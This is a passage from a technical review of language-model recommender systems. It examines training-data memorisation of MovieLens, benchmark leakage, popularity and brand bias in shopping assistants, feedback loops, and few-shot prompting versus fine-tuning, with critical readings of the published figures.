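Llama 3.1 405B has about 330 times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B. Its film coverage is eight times as high, but its user coverage is only 15.3%, compared with 11.0% for the 1B model, and its interaction coverage is 8.3%, compared with 6.5%. Taken literally, these figures mean that the 1B model can name only 2% of the films from their IDs but can reproduce about 65,000 ratings. That would be very strange, which raises the question of whether lucky guesses could produce these numbers.

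Guessing can't explain the figures for users if the scoring was as strict as the paper describes. An exact match includes the zip code, and no zip code is common enough to be a good guess. If near misses counted, always answering with a common combination of gender, age and occupation would score fairly well. The paper reports exact matches, but the description of the released code, *sisinflab's LLM-MemoryInspector*, mentions comparing answers with the data "using similarity metrics", so it is unclear which rule produced the published figures.

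For interactions, the chance rate depends on what counts as correct. The dataset has 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 users, and its film list has 3,883 entries:

- If the model must name the exact next film, a random guess is right 1/3,883 ≈ 0.03% of the time.
- If any film the user rated counts, a random guess is right 1,000,209/(6,040 × 3,883) ≈ 4.3% of the time, and a popular film is right far more often.

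The published coverage of 2.1–9.4% is far above the first rate but close to the second. A model could reach that coverage under the looser rule by naming well-known films for every user.

In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues looked for memorisation in the internal activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model instead of asking it to write out records. They used the activations to separate true statements, such as that *Toy Story* is in MovieLens-1M, from false ones, such as that the invented film *Storymanji* is. Their two methods were right 92% and 94% of the time for films, but only 51–53% for users and ratings, where chance is 50%.

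The film result may only mean that the model can tell real titles from invented ones, as Colacicco and colleagues acknowledge. A better control would use real films that MovieLens lacks. The results for users and ratings don't prove that the model has memorised none of that data, because the method may work badly on strings of numbers.

The same researchers also used a program to search for prompts that recover more records, and scored the answers with Di Palma and colleagues' exact-match rule. Film coverage rose from 1.93% to as much as 18.1% for the 1B model, and from 2.68% to 26% for the 3B model. Coverage of users and ratings stayed below 0.1%, although Di Palma and colleagues had reported 11–13% for users and about 6% for ratings with the same models. A search for better prompts should not recover far less, so a difference in scoring seems the most likely explanation.

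He, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant measurement for next-item tests in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*. They gave each model all of a user's interactions except the last and asked for the last one. On MovieLens-1M, Llama 3 8B got it right 0.03% of the time, Mistral 7B 0.18% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B 0.22%. On Amazon books and beauty products, they measured no memorisation.

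The Llama score is at chance. If the test covered every user, 0.22% is about 13 of 6,040 people, and a model could get that many right just by predicting their tastes. These results make it unlikely that recalled ratings explain much of such models' performance. They don't settle the question for GPT-4o, which neither follow-up tested, or for larger models released since.

### Leaking the data on purpose

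Researchers can test the effect of memorised data by adding a dataset such as MovieLens to a model, since they can't remove it from a finished model's pretraining. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmark Leakage Trap* with Vicuna-7B, an open language model. They sampled 10% of a target dataset, including some of its test data, and mixed it with equal amounts from each of six unrelated datasets on subjects such as news, music and sports goods. They trained a low-rank adapter on this mixture, then built the same seven recommenders on both the original and the altered model.

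The table gives each recommender's AUC on the original model and the relative change after the leak:

| Recommender | How it uses the language model | Films: AUC | Films: change | Books: AUC | Books: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Prompt only, no training | 0.562 | −10.4% | 0.554 | −9.6% |
| Prompt4NR | Learns part of the prompt | 0.702 | −7.2% | 0.717 | −12.5% |
| TALLRec | Fine-tunes on recommendation tasks | 0.704 | −11.7% | 0.730 | +6.2% |
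| PersonPrompt | Learns a token for each user and item | 0.715 | −3.3% | 0.721 | +7.0% |
| CoLLM-MF | Adds vectors from matrix factorisation | 0.723 | +6.3% | 0.803 | +3.9% |
| CoLLM-DIN | Adds vectors from another recommender | 0.718 | +4.6% | 0.819 | −4.5% |
| BinLLM | Adds collaborative signals as binary codes | 0.738 | +6.0% | 0.821 | −9.1% |

The leak lowered the score in 8 of 14 cases and changed the ranking of the methods. On books, BinLLM was well ahead of PersonPrompt before the leak and behind it afterwards.

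The two parts of the mixture had opposite effects on film recommendation. Leaking only MovieLens data raised TALLRec's AUC by 25.0%, CoLLM-MF's by 13.9% and BinLLM's by 14.6%. Adding only the unrelated data lowered them by 25.6%, 12.2% and 15.5%. Unrelated data in the same format as MovieLens made little difference, while lists of music tags or product attributes reduced performance. The losses therefore seem to come from training on unsuitable text, which is a separate problem from contamination.

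Zhang, Peng and colleagues also checked whether BinLLM had learned something general about film tastes or had memorised answers. They split the test set into user–item pairs that were in the leaked data and pairs that weren't. BinLLM's AUC on films rose by 29.3% for the leaked pairs, to 0.959, but by only 2.6% for the others. On books, the gains were 11.1% and 1.0%. This is the clearest evidence that leaked answers can raise a recommender's score without making it much better at recommending.

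The sizes of the effects are less trustworthy than their direction. If a tenth of the test pairs leaked, gains of 29.3% and 2.6% on the two groups should raise the overall AUC by less than 10%, but the reported rise is 14.6%. The paper warns that its separate experiments used different samples and that their numbers need not match. However, BinLLM has the same AUC, 0.7823, under two different leakage mixtures, which is unlikely for independent runs.

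The simulation also can't estimate how much ordinary pretraining inflates published scores. Vicuna's adapter was trained just before the test on a small set of recommendation prompts with the answers attached. In pretraining, the MovieLens ratings would be a tiny part of the text and would appear as rows of ID numbers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues argue that their estimate is conservative because full training could fit the leaked data at least as well as a low-rank adapter. This is true if both are trained only on the leaked data, but a model in pretraining is also fitted to all the other text.

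The starting point is also uncertain, because the "clean" Vicuna's pretraining data may have included MovieLens. ICL, the only training-free recommender in the table, fell to chance level under the mixed leak and was not included in the experiment with MovieLens data alone. The simulation therefore does not estimate how much leaked answers help a model that recommends from a prompt alone.

The effect also varies across other base models. With BinLLM on films, the mixed leak raised AUC by 3.7% for Qwen2 7B but lowered it by 2.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. These results don't support using a single correction factor for contaminated benchmarks.

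### Comparing requests from before and after the cutoff

A more natural experiment compares a model's results on data from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Eberhard, Ruprechter and Helic (2024) did this in *Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders*. They gave film requests from Reddit to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose cutoff was September 2021. The model listed ten titles for each request, without being shown any examples. Their metric, F1@10, combines the share of the model's ten titles that Reddit users had also suggested with the share of those users' suggestions that the model listed.

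| Requests | Number | F1@10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 to July 2017 | 296 | 0.196 | 0.181–0.211 |
| October 2021 to July 2024 | 236 | 0.167 | 0.151–0.181 |

The score probably fell by about 15%, although Eberhard and colleagues describe the decline as not significant. The two intervals overlap very slightly, but overlap is not the right test of whether a difference is significant. If the samples are treated as independent, the difference of 0.0295 has a standard error of about 0.011, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

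Contamination is only one possible reason for the 15% fall. Some good answers to the later requests were films released after the cutoff, which couldn't have been in the model's training data. The later threads also contained more suggestions, which lowered the highest possible F1@10 from 0.57 to 0.54. People labelled the films in the earlier threads, while GPT-4o labelled those in the later ones. But the later requests may also have been easier in some respects, which would hide part of the effect of contamination. The fall is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the inflation.

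The result is still fairly reassuring for this kind of task. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on the later requests, which it couldn't have seen, than the best conventional method scored on the earlier ones. That method was doc2vec, an older method that turns texts into vectors, and its F1@10 was 0.126. The comparison would be stronger if doc2vec had also ranked films for the later requests.

### What a clean test needs

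The surest protection is to test on interactions that didn't exist when the model was trained. Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest using only interactions from after the model's release. This is safer than relying on the stated training cutoff, because developers may add newer text in later stages of training.

Tests on new interactions and tests on new items measure different things. If a model released in June ranks old films for people who made their choices in September, it can't have memorised those choices, but it can still use what it learned about the films in training, which is a legitimate advantage. It doesn't have that advantage with films released in August. A service that stocks both old and new items needs both tests, with separate scores.

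Any comparison with an earlier period also needs baselines that have no pretraining, such as the most-popular list, BM25 and a SASRec model trained on each period's own past data. They show whether the later period was simply harder. If L is the language model's score and B is a baseline's, a rough estimate of the inflation is

(L_before − L_after) − (B_before − B_after)

In an invented example, a language model's Recall@10 falls from 0.30 on interactions before its training cutoff to 0.24 on later ones, while BM25's falls from 0.20 to 0.18. BM25 has no pretraining, so the change of period accounts for about 0.02 of the model's drop, and the other 0.04 may be due to memorisation. Both periods should use the same older items, because otherwise the estimate also includes any drop caused by new items missing from the model's training data.

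The other option is to test on private logs, because a shop's unpublished purchase records can't have reached a model through the public web, even if they are years old. But outsiders can't check the results, and a shop that sends its records to a hosted model should make sure the provider won't train on them. Public test sets made from recent data can be checked, but they are clean only for models that predate them.

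Inventing test data is harder for recommendation than for other tasks. *Beyond Known Facts (2026)* generates facts with future dates to test how well language models extract structured information from text, and finds that they perform worse on these facts. An extraction test needs only a text and the facts in it, but a recommendation test needs people's real choices, because invented choices would only measure agreement with whoever invented them.

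Fresh data doesn't prevent every leak. *RecRankerEval (2025)*, a reproduction of an earlier language-model recommender called RecRanker, found that some of the original prompts for scoring items one at a time contained the correct answer. To check for this, researchers need only search each prompt for information from the hidden interactions.

Researchers could check published MovieLens results for memorisation without new data by running the same prompts with the user's real ID, with another user's ID and with no ID. The IDs are arbitrary numbers that carry no information about taste, so if the real ID gives better recommendations, the model must be recalling something about that user. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out memorisation, because a long list of films can identify a user without an ID.

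## Do language models favour items they have read about most?

A recommender has popularity bias if it recommends well-known items more often than users' tastes justify. Language models could pick this up from their training text, which has far more about *Titanic* than about most films. Some studies find that the models entrench famous brands, while others find that they favour popular items less than systems trained on clicks do. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies count as popular and what they compare the models with.

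### How a famous title can win

When a service ranks titles by their probability after a user's history, each score has two parts:

log P(title | history) = log P(title) + log [P(title | history) / P(title)]

A language model's score for a title, given a user's history, combines how likely the title is without any history and how much the history raises that probability, which is known as pointwise mutual information. A famous title can rank highest just because it is likely without any history.

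Take again the user who has watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *Total Recall* and *The Matrix*. *Dark City* is a science-fiction film much less famous than *Titanic*, and *Alien Matrix* is an invented amateur film. The log-probabilities are also invented:

| Title | Without history | After the history | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | −6.0 | −5.5 | 0.5 |
| *Dark City* | −10.0 | −6.5 | 3.5 |
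| *Alien Matrix* | −20.0 | −15.0 | 5.0 |

Ranking films by the log probability of their titles after a user's viewing history can put *Titanic* above *Dark City*, even if the history barely affects the score for *Titanic*. Subtracting each title's log probability without the history leaves only the rise due to the history, which puts *Dark City* ahead. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed this correction in *Surface Form Competition* for multiple-choice questions, where equivalent answers such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability between them. They measure the baseline within the context of the task. For films, the baseline could be the title's probability after "One film I watched is", so that everyday uses of the word "heat" don't make the film *Heat* seem more famous.

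The correction works poorly for very rare titles. *Alien Matrix* now comes first only because it repeats two words from the history. The log-probability of a rare title can also rise further. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rise can't exceed −log P(title), which is 6 for *Titanic* and 20 for *Alien Matrix*. The model was trained on so little text about rare titles that its probabilities for them, with and without the history, are unreliable.

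Recommenders that count clicks have a related problem. *A Probabilistic Model for the Cold-Start Problem in Rating Prediction* (2017) points out that the same quantity is minus infinity for two items that no user has clicked together. *History-Conditioned Joint-Prefix Alignment for Generative Recommendation* (2026) relies more on overall frequencies where observations are few. Similarly, a shop can rely on a language model's guess until customers' reactions accumulate.

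A language model doesn't supply such counts. A simple alternative is to subtract only a share α of log P(title). In the example, any α between 0.25 and 0.85 puts *Dark City* first.

If the model writes out a ranking instead, there is no separate term to subtract, but popularity can still affect the result. Hou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 ranked popular items higher, though less so when the prompt stressed the user's history.

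### Popular on the web or popular in the shop

How often people write about an item can differ from how often a service's customers choose it. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) measured popularity in text by counting item names in Dolma, an open collection of 3.1 trillion tokens. Language models generally predicted preferences better in shopping domains whose item names were more common in Dolma. The comparison covered only books, clothing, electronics and kitchen goods, so other differences between the domains could explain the result. Better predictions for items that are written about more also don't prove that a model recommends them too often.

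Popularity in a model's training text differs most from popularity among users for new products, small markets and local tastes. A small country's favourite shop, for example, may hardly appear in the training text.

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They asked the questions in English from Sweden in March 2025. Each model's favourite in a topic appeared among its top five suggestions in 70–76% of answers on average. Tesla appeared in about 90% of answers about electric cars, although BYD sold more of them worldwide. Gemini suggested the US company Verizon in 88% of answers about telephone and internet providers, although Verizon would be of little use to someone in Sweden.

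The tilt towards the United States is harder to judge. Nine of GPT-4o's top ten cities for a weekend away were in the US, whereas none of the ten cities with the most international visitors is. But weekend trips are often domestic, and it may be reasonable to assume that someone writing in English is American. The result for universities is more convincing. GPT-4o recommended US universities about nine times as often as European ones, although the QS world top ten had four from the US and five from Europe.

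Even so, removing popularity altogether would usually make recommendations less accurate, because people choose popular things more often. In the earlier test of GPT-3.5 on films, a list of the most popular films beat every prompt. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (2026) separated popularity from the rest of a trained recommender's score. Adding popularity back raised NDCG@50 but reduced the novelty of the recommendations and the share of the catalogue they covered.

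An established shop could therefore replace one kind of popularity with the other:

score = log P(title | history) − α log P(title) + log P_shop(title)

Here P_shop is the item's share of the shop's own sales. The formula assumes that the rise means the same in the shop as in general text. The shop still has to guess P_shop for a new product, which has no sales.

### Compared with systems trained on clicks

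Recommenders trained on clicks have their own version of the problem. *Cross Pairwise Ranking for Unbiased Item Recommendation* (2022) shows that a common training method makes the score estimate

relevance + log P(the user saw the item, given that it is relevant)

Recommenders trained on a service's clicks score popular items higher than their relevance justifies, because those items have usually had more exposure. A language model that has never trained on those clicks avoids this bias, but its training text introduces another. Only measurement can show which bias is larger.

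Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, made that comparison. They argue that recommending blockbusters to someone who likes blockbusters isn't bias. Their metric therefore compares the recommendations with the user's own history:

bias = mean log popularity of the recommended films − mean log popularity of the user's past films

A film's popularity is its number of ratings. A bias of zero means the two levels match. Taking logarithms keeps a few hits from dominating the average. If one of ten films has 30,000 ratings and the others have 100 each, the ordinary average is 3,090, although nine of the films are obscure. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 177.

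The researchers gave each model a user's viewing history from MovieLens 10M, a larger set of film ratings, and asked for ten more films. They repeated the test on five samples of 1,000 users. UserKNN and ItemKNN are nearest-neighbour methods that compare users and items respectively. The third column converts the bias into a ratio:

| Method | Popularity bias | Ratings per recommended film, relative to the user's own films | Hit rate at 10 |
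|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −4.02 | 0.02 times | 0.001 |
| Most popular | 1.46 | 4.3 times | 0.014 |
| ItemKNN | 0.96 | 2.6 times | 0.282 |
| UserKNN | 0.63 | 1.9 times | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times | 0.067 |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times | 0.057 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 1.5 times | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.5 times | 0.054 |

Three of the four language models had less popularity bias than either nearest-neighbour method. This is good evidence that language models aren't necessarily worse in this respect. But UserKNN's hit rate was five times GPT-4's, and few services would accept that loss of accuracy for a slightly less mainstream list. The hit rate of the most-popular list looks surprisingly low for film ratings, so the accuracy figures need some caution.

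How biased GPT-4 looks towards popular films depends on the baseline. It looks slightly biased compared with the user's own films (its recommendations typically had 1.5 times as many ratings), less biased than UserKNN (0.8 times as many), and extremely biased compared with a random film from the catalogue (about 80 times as many).

Lichtenberg and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. Asking GPT-4 to match the popularity of the user's past films lowered its bias only from 0.39 to 0.34, and its hit rate fell from 0.081 to 0.065. Asking for "indie, niche, or less well-known movies" lowered the bias to −0.97, meaning that the recommended films had about 0.4 times as many ratings as the user's own, but the hit rate fell to 0.005.

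The true loss to users is probably smaller, because films that a user never rated count as misses, and obscure films are the least likely to have a rating. Films missing from the catalogue also count as misses. With the niche prompt, GPT-3.5's unmatched or otherwise invalid suggestions rose from 0.6 to 3.4 in every ten.

*Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* covers more domains, though it too uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. It measures popularity by the average number of training interactions per recommended item, without comparing this with each user's history. The datasets are Facebook Books (1,398 users), Last.FM (1,797) and MovieLens100k (603). RP3β is a collaborative filter that the researchers chose because it keeps recommendations diverse, and the content method matches items by genre and, for books, author:

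| Dataset and method | NDCG@10 | Interactions per recommended item | Less popular ("long-tail") items | Different items recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books: GPT-4 | 0.093 | 40 | 24% | 1,004 of 2,234 |
| Books: RP3β | 0.038 | 44 | 33% | 1,888 |
| Books: content | 0.048 | 7 | 59% | 1,510 |
| Music: GPT-4 | 0.283 | 102 | 13% | 944 of 1,507 |
| Music: RP3β | 0.315 | 153 | 7% | 831 |
| Music: content | 0.223 | 88 | 30% | 1,411 |
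| Films: GPT-4 | 0.182 | 96 | 8% | 553 of 1,862 |
| Films: RP3β | 0.283 | 100 | 6% | 744 |
| Films: content | 0.033 | 24 | 55% | 1,395 |

GPT-4 recommended less popular items on average than RP3β in all three domains, but more popular items than the content method. For films, the content method was so inaccurate that recommending less popular items was little advantage. GPT-4's film recommendations were less diverse than RP3β's, with 553 different titles against 744.

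The paper also reports high novelty for GPT-4 on books, but its novelty metrics count only relevant items, so the scores reflect accuracy as much as novelty. On one of these metrics, GPT-4 scores 0.0353, while a random list of books, which is full of obscure titles, scores 0.0007.

For users with at most ten interactions, GPT-4 had a higher NDCG than RP3β in all three domains (0.054 against 0.035 on books, 0.279 against 0.239 on music, and 0.141 against 0.079 on films). Its recommendations were again less popular on books and music, but on films they averaged 103 interactions, compared with 65 for RP3β. This could be because GPT-4 recommends famous films when it has little information about the user, but the evidence is weak. The published averages imply a group of only 13 film users, for whom GPT-4 found five correct films and RP3β found three.

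Language models lose their possible advantage over click-trained systems when developers fine-tune them on clicks. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) tested LC-Rec, a language model trained on interactions to write item codes. Its recommendations included 24,212 popular items and only 560 less popular ones. This comparison has no baseline from the users' own histories, but with less popular items making up only 2% of recommendations, new items have little chance of being seen.

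### Do shopping assistants favour known brands?

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar on shopping questions in Italy. They collected 19,200 answers about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They measured a brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name. Brands in the most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and source links as the average brand.

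A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred, whether or not the models could search the web. Describing the shopper's circumstances and budget weakened the link somewhat.

The baseline is the average among 1,176 brands that at least one model mentioned five times or more. Brands that the models never named are missing, so the true concentration may be greater. The study also doesn't measure whether shoppers would have been happier with less popular brands, so it can't distinguish bias from a sensible preference for brands people like.

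Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that there is little evidence of popularity bias. They tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on five types of product, with web search off. They base their conclusion on the finding that a brand's salience, as measured by the market research firm Kantar, hardly predicted how prominently the models recommended it. They drew up most of the brand list from market data so that they could see which brands the models left out. When the prompt named only the product, the models never suggested L.L.Bean for hiking jackets or Craftsman for cordless drills.

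The two studies largely agree when "popularity" means the same thing in both. Monaco and colleagues measure popularity by Google search interest, which was the strongest predictor of prominence in the study by Malthouse and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.63. Salience scores were available mainly for leading brands, which also makes a relationship harder to detect. Neither result proves that searches cause recommendations.

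A model may know about a brand that it leaves out of its recommendations. When prompts described a shopper's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the prompts used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. A specific request can therefore lead a model to recommend a brand it usually omits, although real shoppers rarely write in marketing language.

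Experiments that change only the name better isolate the effect of a brand. Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five product pages for each of 24 questions. One page carried either its real brand and product name or invented ones. Its average rank was 3.21 with the real names and 3.65 with the invented ones. An invented product name ranked 0.19 places higher under a little-known real brand than under an invented brand, but well-known and little-known brands did not differ significantly. The ranking apparently depended on whether the model recognised the name at all, not on how famous it was.

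Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a much larger effect when products differed only in brand name. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. One had a real brand name and nine had invented ones. The models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected if names had no effect.

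The advantage was easily offset, though. In a direct comparison, Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. The models differed greatly. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but 22% with Claude. Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rank across all their trials, while the brand name explained 1.2%.

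The brand name therefore matters mostly when products are otherwise evenly matched, which is still bad for new products. A new product has no ratings or reviews, so a lower price may be its only advantage. Sellers also have an incentive to invent evidence, because adding fabricated claims of authority, such as a clinical trial, let the unknown brand win 73% of the time. In the test by Monaco and colleagues, rewriting a page without changing its facts moved it up only about 0.02 places.

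Different language models may favour different products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) gave shopping agents built on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same products to choose from, and the resulting market shares differed greatly between models.

### When recommendations become training data

A small bias can grow if people buy what a system recommends and the system then learns from those purchases. Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated this loop in *EchoTrace*, using data from MovieLens-1M, Amazon books and Yelp. In each of five periods, the system recommended to each active user as many items as that user had actually chosen in that period. The simulation added all these items to the user's history, as if the user had accepted them, and then retrained the system.

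Park and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model. In the first, GPT-4o invented interactions for new items, and in the second, it wrote profiles of users and items. In both cases, they then trained a conventional recommender on the results. The third, A-LLMRec, used the older open model OPT-6.7B to recommend items directly. The metric was the average popularity of the recommended items minus that of the items users had chosen.

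In the first period, the invented interactions and the profiles both led to recommendations of more popular items than users actually chose, on all three datasets. This is awkward for invented interactions, which are meant to help new items. The profiles may distort users' tastes before any ranking takes place. *SPLiT*, a paper on taste summaries written by language models, finds that these summaries over-represent popular genres. Direct recommendation left popularity about the same or slightly lower, possibly because 4–13% of A-LLMRec's recommendations were items that don't exist.

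In EchoTrace, the popularity gap generally widened by the fifth period. This problem isn't unique to language models. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that retraining on purchases concentrated sales on fewer items for most of the recommenders it tested. EchoTrace therefore shows that using a language model doesn't prevent the problem, but it doesn't show that a language model makes the feedback loop worse than an ordinary recommender would.

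Real customers ignore many recommendations, so Park and colleagues repeated the simulation with half of the added interactions taken from users' real choices. The biases persisted but were generally weaker. On MovieLens, A-LLMRec's recall rose by 23.7% over the five periods, whereas it had fallen by up to 6.2% when every added interaction came from its own recommendations.

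## How much does a little training, or training in another domain, add?

Once a service has collected a few hundred ratings, it can put some of them in the prompt as worked examples, fine-tune the language model on them, or start from a model already trained to make recommendations in another domain.

### What examples in the prompt can teach

Examples in a prompt can show a model what form the answer should take, or that a particular service counts three stars as a dislike. Examples from the user's own history can also reveal some of that user's taste. But examples can't supply patterns that only appear across thousands of users, because that many users' records don't fit in a prompt. Even at ten tokens per rating, the million ratings in MovieLens-1M would take up ten million tokens.

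So the gains in the tests described earlier were small, whether the examples came from the user's own history, as with GPT-3.5, or from other people, as with PaLM.

A team at Amazon tried examples on users with no history at all. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Learning for Addressing User Cold-start in Sequential Movie Recommenders*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a new user's demographic details and ten examples, each pairing another user's details with the first film that user watched. The model then invented five films to suit the new user. Recformer, a recommender that represents items by their text, treated the invented films as the user's history and ranked the true next film against 100 random ones. These are the Recall@20 scores for users with no history, where a random order would score 0.20:

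| What stood in for the history | MovieLens-1M | Amazon streaming service |
|---|---|---|
| One random film from the dataset | 0.382 | 0.730 |
| Invented films, random examples | 0.505 | 0.759 |
| Invented films, examples from similar users | 0.516 | 0.777 |

On Amazon's service, Recformer placed the right film in the top 20 for 73% of newcomers even when their entire "history" was one film picked at random (first row). Most of what predicts a newcomer's first choice there is therefore not specific to the newcomer, and is probably the film's popularity. The invented films added little to that. They helped more on MovieLens, but Liang and colleagues didn't test the model without examples, so the gain could come from the demographic details or from pretraining knowledge. Choosing examples from similar users instead of random ones made almost no difference.

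The table also shows the better of two ways of using the invented films. On MovieLens, putting all five into one history worked better, while making a separate history from each film and averaging the resulting vectors scored below the random-film baseline. On Amazon's data, averaging worked better. A service would have to find out which method works better for it. It would also have to prepare the films in advance, because inventing them took 72 seconds per user on MovieLens and 175 on Amazon's data.

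For MovieLens users with one to five past films, recall doubled from 0.30 to 0.60 in the best case. Most scores in that group are multiples of 0.05, which suggests it has only about 20 users, so the doubling may come from just six of them.

### Examples against fine-tuning

Halimeh, Freese and Müller (2025), in *LLMs For Warm and Cold Next-Item Recommendation*, compared prompting with and without an example and fine-tuning on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to pick a MovieLens user's next film from ten candidates. The researchers marked a random tenth of all films as new and kept the new films in the test out of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned on 4,711 users and tested on 683 others. The example in the prompt came from the user's own history, as in the test of GPT-3.5. These are the shares of correct first choices:

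| Method | Warm films | New films |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| BERT, judging whether a title follows the history | 0.267 | 0.182 |
| Llama, no example | 0.289 | 0.112 |
| Llama, one example | 0.343 | 0.088 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.401 | 0.210 |

One example helped with warm films but not with new ones, where the model stayed at chance. Fine-tuning helped with both by nearly the same amount, 0.112 for warm films and 0.098 for new ones.

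In Halimeh and colleagues' table, the performance gap between warm and new films was 0.177 before fine-tuning, when the model had no recommendation training on either group, and 0.191 afterwards. Most of the gap must therefore come from how they built the test. For warm films, the model had to predict the last film in a user's history. For new films, it had to predict the first new film the user reached, which often came early, so the model had fewer past films to go on. This makes the remaining gap weak evidence for their conclusion that new items are still hard for fine-tuned models.

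Fine-tuning taught the model more than the answer format. Before training, 5–6% of its answers named no film on the list, and afterwards none did. Even if every one of those repaired answers had been correct, they would account for only about half of the gain. The rest must come from learning something that also applies to films outside the fine-tuning data, perhaps how MovieLens users move from one film to the next. However, Llama's pretraining text surely discussed many of these films, since all of them date from 2000 or earlier.

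Without any recommendation training, BERT performed nearly as well on new films as the fine-tuned model, which is far larger. When Halimeh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small number of examples, it did worse than the same model with a plain prompt.

### TALLRec and the first few hundred examples

A well-known early result, from *TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), points the other way. *TALLRec* trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model of the time, first on general instructions and then on as few as 16 recommendation examples. Each example listed some items a user liked and some the user disliked, named a new item, and gave the right answer, "Yes" or "No", to whether the user would enjoy it. In one example, the user liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars*, and the answer for *Iron Man* was "No". Because the training used low-rank adapters, one gaming graphics card was enough.

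Their metric was AUC, computed on items that users had liked and disliked, so chance is 0.5. The conventional figures are for the best of six models, including SASRec:

| Training examples | Films: TALLRec | Films: best conventional | Books: TALLRec | Books: best conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.672 | 0.509 | 0.564 | 0.501 |
| 64 | 0.675 | 0.517 | 0.604 | 0.501 |
| 256 | 0.720 | 0.542 | 0.644 | 0.502 |

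The conventional models had only the same 16 to 256 training examples, so those that must learn a vector for every film could hardly do better than chance. The comparison is relevant to a shop in its first week, but an established shop would train SASRec on all its records.

The sixteen examples probably got the model to use what it had already learned, since so few can't teach it much about what people like to watch. Without this training, the language models that Bao and colleagues tried scored about 0.5, and ChatGPT either refused to answer or always said yes. The transfer test supports the same reading, because a model fine-tuned only on film ratings did about as well on books as one fine-tuned on book ratings. The films came from MovieLens and the books from BookCrossing, a separate service, so the film ratings can't have taught the model the habits of BookCrossing's readers. But films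 and books are similar domains, since both consist of titled works that people discuss at length online, so the result is weak evidence about transfer from films to, say, garden tools.

This reading would also explain the conflict with Halimeh and colleagues. Their newer Llama already gave valid answers about 94% of the time, so there were fewer invalid answers for a few examples to correct. They also gave the model a different task, picking the next film from a list instead of judging whether a user would like a given one.

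A model can also get a high AUC over all users without capturing personal taste. It can do so by predicting that most people will like *The Godfather*, or that a user who has liked nearly everything so far will like the next film. The average effects in the first section's fuller model, μ + b_i + b_u, capture only these two patterns and would have made a useful baseline.

### Where do conventional models overtake?

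A larger test followed within months. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *CoLLM*, trained TALLRec and several conventional models on 33,891 MovieLens ratings and 727,468 Amazon book ratings, using Vicuna-7B as the language model. Besides AUC, they computed it separately for each user and averaged the results, which removes the credit for recognising generous raters. DIN is a click-prediction model that weighs each past item by its relevance to the candidate. The last two rows add learned vectors to the language model:

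| Method | Films: AUC | Films: AUC within users | Books: AUC | Books: AUC within users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.713 | 0.557 |
| SASRec | 0.708 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.571 |
| DIN | 0.717 | 0.646 | 0.816 | 0.615 |
| TALLRec | 0.710 | 0.682 | 0.738 | 0.598 |
| CoLLM with matrix factorisation | 0.730 | 0.688 | 0.811 | 0.623 |
| CoLLM with DIN | 0.735 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.647 |

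On films, TALLRec's AUC with 33,891 ratings was about the same as with 256 in the earlier study. The two studies used different datasets and language models, but this suggests that the text-only method gets most of its benefit from the first few hundred examples. On books, its AUC drops from 0.738 to 0.598 when each user's items are compared only with each other. Much of the higher figure therefore doesn't reflect personal taste.

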